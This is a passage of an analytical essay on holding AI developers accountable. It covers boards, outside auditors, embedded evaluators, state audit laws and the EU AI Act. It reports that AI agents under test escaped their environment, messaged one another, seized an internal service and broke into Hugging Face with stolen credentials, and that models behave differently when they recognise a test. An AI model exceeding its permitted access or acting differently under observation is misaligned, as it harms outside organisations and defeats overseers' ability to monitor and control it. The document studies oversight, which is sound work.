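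The record of Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, is more informative. In 2019 it followed its ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to protect schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid the outcry. The bad publicity seems to have influenced the company more than the board's vote did. Such a board can ask questions and publish, but it has none of the stronger powers.

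Some developers have gone further and changed who controls the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still governed the business. On 17 November, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

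The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not keep him out, because staff and investors could take the company's value elsewhere. A law firm's review for the new board attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, so the episode did not test whether directors could stop a dangerous model. Schuett uses it to show how much can go wrong when a board distrusts what executives tell it, though he doubts anyone can say what an internal audit team would have changed.

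When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors of the business. The safety committee is part of the foundation's board. This keeps the committee formally separate from the company's shareholders, but the foundation's wealth now depends heavily on the value of its shares in the company.

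Anthropic chose a different structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold no shares in the company but can elect and remove some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the Trust so that this number would grow to a majority of the board. The Trust cannot itself halt a training run or a release, only choose directors who might. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

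In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues noted that the company was preparing to list its shares. A public listing exposes directors to investors who can react to a delay within minutes, and it makes the rule that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust more important. Anyone relying on the Trust should check the company's current charter for how large that majority must be, which shares count towards it, and how many directors the trustees can appoint.

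### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The incident is the best-documented failure of internal control at a frontier developer so far. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What happened or came to light | What OpenAI's staff did |
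|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission | Nobody grasped the wider significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took it offline, made fixes and resumed the tests |
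| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Nothing, as nobody had noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in | They asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials | They told Hugging Face, and OpenAI went public the next day |

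In May, one team at OpenAI saw messages from the agents but was not the team that would have understood them. In early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know how significant such messages were. Rosenbacke and colleagues put the delay between the first signs and full recognition at about two months. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face, which could see nothing inside OpenAI, had meanwhile detected the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it.

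OpenAI staff discussed whether to stop the test on 27 June, so presumably someone there could have stopped it. But they seem to have lacked a rule for when to stop and a person clearly responsible for the decision. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and to clarify who may pause a test or isolate a system. It is also building a tool that would end a test automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialists similarly urged companies to define in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident.

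OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap. An employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents doing its internal work, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI believes that if its existing monitoring had covered that system, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal auditor could have found the gap months earlier by asking for a list of unmonitored systems. An audit that started only after the first signs in May would probably have been too late, because even a rapid review might not have finished by July.

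It is less clear how harshly to judge the staff. Jake Williams, one of the specialists IANS quoted, called the failure to add monitoring after the early discoveries "nothing short of negligence". However, the on-call staff in June had only one alert and did not know what would follow. OpenAI accepts only that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Outsiders have had little chance to settle the question. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the decisions made in May and June. Most of what the public knows about those decisions therefore comes from OpenAI's own investigation and from advisers the company hired. According to OpenAI (2026), the board's safety committee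 oversaw the investigation.

People also disagree about what kind of failure this was. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI of treating poor corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI. The disagreement is smaller than their title suggests, because the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) also says that the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic security practices. The panel's graver worry is that more capable agents may learn to understand safeguards and plan around them. If the panel is right, better procedures at OpenAI would have prevented this incident but might not prevent a later one.

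After the incident, OpenAI's management also changed the company's internal checks. It began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety rulebook, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It also dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage. A team that management can dissolve is in a weak position to challenge management, though the new arrangement may turn out better than the old one.

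After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own evaluation transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it scanned about 141,000 and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed similar behaviour by its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No outsider could have found Anthropic's cases without access to the transcripts, which is a good argument for internal control. But a rival's disclosure prompted the search, and Anthropic decided for itself what to search for and what to count.

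### Risks that suit internal control

Internal control suits risks that only insiders can see or that require action within hours. Agents that misbehave in testing are the clearest example. Once OpenAI's staff took the July alert seriously, they began shutting down the tests the same day, faster than any regulator or court could have acted. Internal control also suits stolen passwords, customer accounts used to plan attacks, and everyday errors in organisations that use AI. The benefits office, for example, can compare its model's flags with its caseworkers' findings every week and switch the model off when the error rate jumps. In all these cases, the staff on duty need permission to stop the system first and explain later.

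A risk officer's veto works much less well when stopping costs the company money over months instead of hours. Pausing a test for an afternoon is cheap, but postponing a major model may let a competitor get ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A risk officer at one of these companies cannot solve that problem, however independent she is, because her veto doesn't bind rivals.

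Internal control also fails when the executives are the risk, for instance when a company uses AI to gain power over a market or a government. Everyone in the three lines works for the company, and only the board can overrule its leaders. Internal control gives people outside the company no right to an explanation either. An internal auditor may discover that a bank's models reject applicants with short credit histories, and report this to the directors, without anyone telling the applicants.

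## Outside auditors and evaluators

The usual remedy for the weaknesses of internal control is to bring in an outside assessor. Some assessors carry out audits, which check an organisation or system against a stated standard, and others carry out evaluations, which measure what a system does or can do. Neither term indicates how much power the assessor has. An assessor who can read every record, and whose bad report takes the product off the market, has close control over the company. One who sees only what the company selects, and reports only to the company, is more like a consultant.

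### Five choices that decide an assessor's power

Suppose the city council wants an outside firm to check the benefits office's fraud model. If the software company chooses and pays the firm, the firm knows it may lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. The firm has less reason to please the company if the council chooses and pays it instead, although the council may also hope to hear that it bought a good product.

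Someone also has to decide what the firm can see. If it can see only the model's outputs, it can submit invented claims and count which ones the model flags. This may reveal that the model makes more mistakes about single parents, but not why, or whether caseworkers check the flags. Internal documents would show which tests the company ran and what it found. With employee-level access, the firm could search the logs, use the company's own tools and question its engineers, and so find problems nobody had thought to mention. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that having a million documents is no better than having none.

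The firm then needs a standard specific enough for a model to fail. A requirement to be "fair" is too vague, but a model can fail a requirement that wrong flags be no more than 25% more common in one group than in another. A company that writes its own standard can write one it expects to pass. The scope of the assessment matters as much as the standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. The warning is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and might benefit from stricter rules for assessors.

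The last two choices are whether the firm may publish its findings and what has to happen after a bad one. The table shows how a firm's power changes with its terms of engagement, even when its staff and skills stay the same.

| Terms of the assessment | Highest power the firm's work supports |
|---|---|
| The company answers the firm's questions and keeps the report private | Ask |
| The firm can also search decision records and interview staff | Inspect |
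| The firm can also publish findings the company dislikes | Publish |
| The council's contract obliges the company to fix any fault the firm confirms | Require changes |
| The law forbids the office to use a model that has not passed | Stop |
| A regulator can fine the company on the strength of the report | Punish |

In the last three rows, the firm supplies the evidence, but somebody else imposes the consequences. An assessor can therefore become much more powerful without changing its methods if a contract or law attaches a consequence to its report.

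Companies also hire outsiders for reasons that have little to do with accountability. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessors who test whether a developer's safety conclusions are sound from those who provide expertise or staff the developer lacks. Filling such gaps can make a model safer, but it should not count as an independent check.

### Arthur Andersen and the limits of reputation

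People who defend letting companies pay their own auditors usually argue that an auditor's business depends on its reputation, so it should refuse to risk that reputation for one client. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes this argument for AI auditors, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed as a result of approving the energy company Enron's accounts.

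The case supports the argument only in part. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so an honest report would have put both fees at risk. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after hiding large debts from investors in its accounts. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients. Andersen was punished only after investors had lost their money, and the fear of punishment had not kept its audit honest.

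Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act set up a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them, and it limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Companies also continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues created an audit market that worked differently, because they knew of no existing one that did.

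### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories told researchers that they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably taking no measurements.

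Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed audit and left the rest under the old system.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
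| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit and with the same methods. Near the end of the trial, they also visited factories under the old system so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the re-checks found levels above it. Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%.

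In the second year of the reform, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly at factories that neither chose nor paid them. This is good evidence that the reform worked more by changing the terms of the job than by attracting better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at the factories with reformed audits were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because of cleaner waste water. Yet the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions and many of them still exceeded the limits afterwards. These factories probably responded most because they had the most reason to fear what the regulator would do with honest reports. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions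 were closure notices or orders to cut off the factory's power or water, compared with under 10% for factories just over the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that each change depends on the others because without re-checks, for instance, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. They roughly estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to see every problem, since re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

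### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues think the conflict of interest exists in every market where outsiders audit companies, but they caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. Whether the results hold for AI depends largely on the kind of system.

The match is close for models that make many similar decisions about people, such as the fraud model or a tool that ranks job applicants. With funding and a new law, but no new scientific research, a regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on the organisations that use such models, and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the tests on the same records.

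The match is much weaker for frontier developers. In Gujarat a re-check repeated a standard measurement with standard equipment, but no standard measurement exists for whether a model would deceive its developer, so two honest evaluators could disagree. The trial also began with 42 audit firms, whereas only a few groups can evaluate a frontier model in depth. Assigning those groups at random would change little if every developer already uses the same ones. New evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have this kind of learning to do first. The Gujarat regulator could also shut a factory down, and honest reports would probably have done less without that threat.

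A proposal from Anthropic borrows part of the Gujarat design. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants the law to require the largest developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and it suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. If developers had a strong influence on the ratings, evaluators would again have a reason to please them.

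### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tools. The fine for a violation is up to $1,500 a day.

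The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144, however, sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break others.

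For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, but the study could not establish how many of the other employers had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for instance by counting for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two employers using the same software can reach opposite conclusions. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have done an audit and not published it.

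It is often safer for an employer not to publish an audit. Bad results could help a rejected applicant to sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing. This may be why nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8. We can't learn much from them about the tools whose audits nobody posted.

Auditors also had little guidance and often little access to the tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor, or a standards body, decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent these tools from software companies outside the city's control, and employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the tools' inner workings or training data.

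The city agency in charge of enforcement relied on complaints, which work poorly for a harm that applicants seldom notice. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for its clients, gives the details. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

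Auditors in Gujarat's old system filed false reports, but under New York's Local Law 144 most of the reports never appeared, and better-paid or better-chosen auditors would not have fixed that. The city would have needed a register of the tools in use, a scope that employers could not define for themselves, and staff who looked for missing audits without waiting for a complaint. The Comptroller's review also shows the value of re-checking the regulator's work, because the city's own figure of one problem in 32 would have suggested that the law was working.

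### How many cases an auditor has to check

Even an honest auditor with full access may miss a rare mistake. If a model makes a certain mistake in a fraction *r* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases are all free of it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a mistake that occurs in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 gives a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing a mistake needs to check about 3 ÷ *r* cases.

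| How often the fault occurs | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can prove. If an auditor checks 300 of the benefits office's decisions and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be close to 1%. In an office that handles 100,000 claims a year, that would mean wrong decisions for nearly 1,000 people.

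Faults that affect a small group are easier to miss. Suppose single parents make 5% of claims and the model wrongly flags 1% of those claims. A random sample of 300 claims will include only about 15 from single parents, and the chance of seeing even one of these mistakes is about 14%. An auditor who suspects such a problem should draw 300 claims from single parents alone, which requires access to records that identify them.

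For very rare faults, access to a company's own logs matters more than extra testing. Anthropic searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found only four cases of unauthorised access. If each case appeared in only one transcript, an outsider with a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Software can search all the transcripts, but it finds only what people have set it to look for or what it can identify as suspicious.

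Evaluators can also try to provoke faults, a method called red-teaming. This can quickly expose faults that random testing would miss for years. But it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter them, and if evaluators fail to provoke a fault, they may just not have been inventive enough.

Audits that rely on sampling suit discrimination and everyday errors much better than rare disasters. If a fault occurs once in a million requests, a model that handles a million requests a day will produce it about once a day, but an evaluator who runs 100,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

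### Evaluators inside frontier developers

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a frontier model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally, as happened at OpenAI in July. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every system, and testing the finished model can't reveal them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research is itself an evaluator and stands to gain from deeper access, but the Hugging Face incident supports its first two points.

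On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like that of its own risk staff. Sam Altman promised "employee level" access at OpenAI. By mid-November both companies had announced their first such arrangements.

| Evaluator | Host | Work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assesses risks with employee-like access and publishes the results |
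| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Investigates whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Reviews OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

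Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information from its reports. Amodei said this covers security, legally privileged and proprietary material, and that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

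The terms at OpenAI are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes separately scoped projects in which evaluators get the access their project needs. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce has six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR can set its own priorities, but in the first phase only within one training run. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under a White House accord that calls for outside auditors.

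Mowshowitz sets out the publication terms that Apollo Research negotiated. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding that is merely embarrassing. Apollo Research can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

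That restriction on staff conversations could matter a great deal, because talking to people would have been the main way to learn why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue in June. If an engineer said that a manager had dismissed a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the statement out of the report, and readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

The narrow scopes have a similar drawback. An evaluator who examined only a single training run would probably have missed the unmonitored test system behind the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's project covers internal use of models, so it has a better chance of catching such a gap.

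Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, since the main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be to Goodfire's credit, but the possibility of such an offer is a conflict of interest that a ban on holding shares doesn't cover.

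Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who have a desk inside a company and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the evaluators would come to see things as the company does. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and short projects leave less time for friendships to form. But replacing evaluators frequently also wastes what they have learned. One compromise is Gujarat's rule that auditors can work at one factory for at most three years in a row, although the rule alone did not keep them honest.

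Embedded evaluators can inspect far more than earlier outside testers could, and can publish with some limits, but the company still decides whether to pause a training run or delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Because the companies volunteered, they can let the agreements lapse.

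### Audit laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

A legal duty would prevent a company from ending its audits at will. In October 2026 the Transparency Coalition reported that three states had enacted laws on AI auditing that year. The coalition, an advocacy group, had advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The act requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and update it annually.

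California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to bring interested parties together to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the term many American proposals use for outside assessors of AI. California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia has so far only asked for advice, through HB 797, which directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors. Legislators could consider a bill early in 2027.

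These laws address different weaknesses. Illinois imposes an audit duty that companies can't drop, and because it covers a small group of well-known companies, a missing audit should be easier to notice there than in New York. A register like California's lets the state exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors if somebody checks their work. Gujarat also certified its auditors, but auditors there still invented readings because they seldom lost their certificates for it. The Transparency Coalition's account mentions no state that will assign auditors or pay them from a central fund, which were the main changes in the Gujarat reform.

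Under the Illinois law, each developer writes its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that framework. The best-known general standard, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. An annual external audit has the same timing problem as an internal one. Companies that need to comply should take the starting dates and exact duties from the enacted texts, because the differences between these laws matter more than what they have in common.

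### When methods lag behind models

A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to assess frontier models well, so better access and stricter laws would only make reports look more reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use a model, and disagree about which risks matter most.

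Models that react to being tested make this worse. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they thought was talking to them, even when the task was the same. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

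The problem also undermines the sampling arithmetic, which assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it doesn't, three million clean tests could be weak evidence of how it behaves outside them. Chiodo proposes sampling what the model does when it doesn't think it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, so an evaluator needs records of real use as well as tests designed to provoke problems.

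The objection is strongest against evaluations that try to predict what a model might do, and much weaker against audits of what a company has done. An auditor needs no new science to check whether monitoring covers every system, whether anyone answered last month's alerts, or whether the person authorized to stop a test knows they have that authority. OpenAI failed on points like these. A company or legislature that appoints assessors now could require firm conclusions on these points and ask for a plain statement of uncertainty about the rest. Apollo Research has said that its reports on OpenAI will list the questions it could not assess.

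Weak methods do the most harm when people treat a report as a certificate of safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company might use a passed audit to argue against stricter rules or to defend itself after an accident. Laws that require audits should therefore not promise legal protection to companies that pass, at least until assessors can show that their tests predict how models behave in use.

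## Regulators, courts and liability

An auditor's unfavorable report changes little unless somebody can act on it. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a factory, which gave polluters a reason to fear honest readings. Regulators and courts both exercise this legal accountability, but a regulator can set conditions before a system harms anyone, while a court usually gets involved afterwards, when somebody sues.

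### Legal tools, from disclosure to bans

The table lists six legal tools, roughly from the loosest control to the closest.

| Tool | Example | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | California's SB 53 makes frontier developers publish their safety frameworks | Harms that outsiders can recognise once they have the facts |
| Inspection | The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model | Harms that victims don't notice, such as discrimination |
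| Order to change | A bank supervisor tells a bank to hold more capital | Frequent faults that somebody can measure and fix |
| Approval before release | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices | Severe harms that tests can predict |
| Withdrawal | California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars | Dangers that emerge only in use |
| Ban | The EU forbids social scoring | Uses that no safeguard would make acceptable |

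This ranking is only approximate, because a ban costs a company nothing if it never wanted to adopt the banned practice, while an order to change its main product could be very expensive.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared regulating companies before they cause harm with holding them liable afterwards. He thought liability works better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only when something has gone wrong. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

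Some features of AI favour liability and others favour regulation. Frontier developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability, but none of them could compensate the victims of a pandemic, which favours regulation. Finding discrimination that its victims don't notice requires a regulator that carries out inspections, but a court or tribunal may be enough for someone whose benefit has stopped.

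### Who checks what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses all of these tools on different kinds of AI. It bans nine practices outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, since December 2026, AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act*). The last ban followed a scandal over images connected with the platform X's Grok tool. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in January 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

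A second group, "high-risk" systems, includes tools for screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit and deciding who gets public benefits. The fraud model would probably belong in this group if the benefits office were in Europe. The software company, as its "provider", would have to manage the model's risks, document how it works and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

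| Kind of AI | Who checks it before sale | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit tools | The provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or an outside body | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law names | From 2 August 2028 |
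| General-purpose models | The provider, though the Commission can evaluate them | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The outside body is usually a "notified body", a testing organisation that a member state has authorised. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains when a biometric system needs one. A provider that has fully applied the official European standards may check the system itself. If it hasn't, or if no such standards exist, a notified body must check it. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

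So the company that profits from selling the fraud model would also decide whether it passes. This conflict of interest is even plainer than the one in Gujarat, where the factory needed someone else to write the false report. As safeguards, the provider must keep documents that a national authority can inspect later, and must repeat the check after a substantial change to the system. The Commission can also extend outside checks to these systems, taking into account how well self-checks have worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

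The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and testing. The delay may produce better checks, because a provider can't show that it meets a standard that hasn't been written. Meanwhile, Europeans treated wrongly by a hiring or benefits model have to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data. Even for rules already in force, Data Protection Report (2026) points out that national enforcement can begin in practice only when governments have set up the authorities responsible for it.

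### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, explains how to do this. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, report to the AI Office on each model and notify it of serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's requirements either way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

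Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. Its strongest measure, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, is to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply with such a request, withholds information or refuses access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

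The Commission has real authority to stop a model, but that authority concerns the market. A model doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, and the article on the Commission's powers doesn't explicitly cover halting a training run or an internal test. The Commission can require "mitigation measures" after an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. A halt might count as one, but that would be a weak basis for acting within hours.

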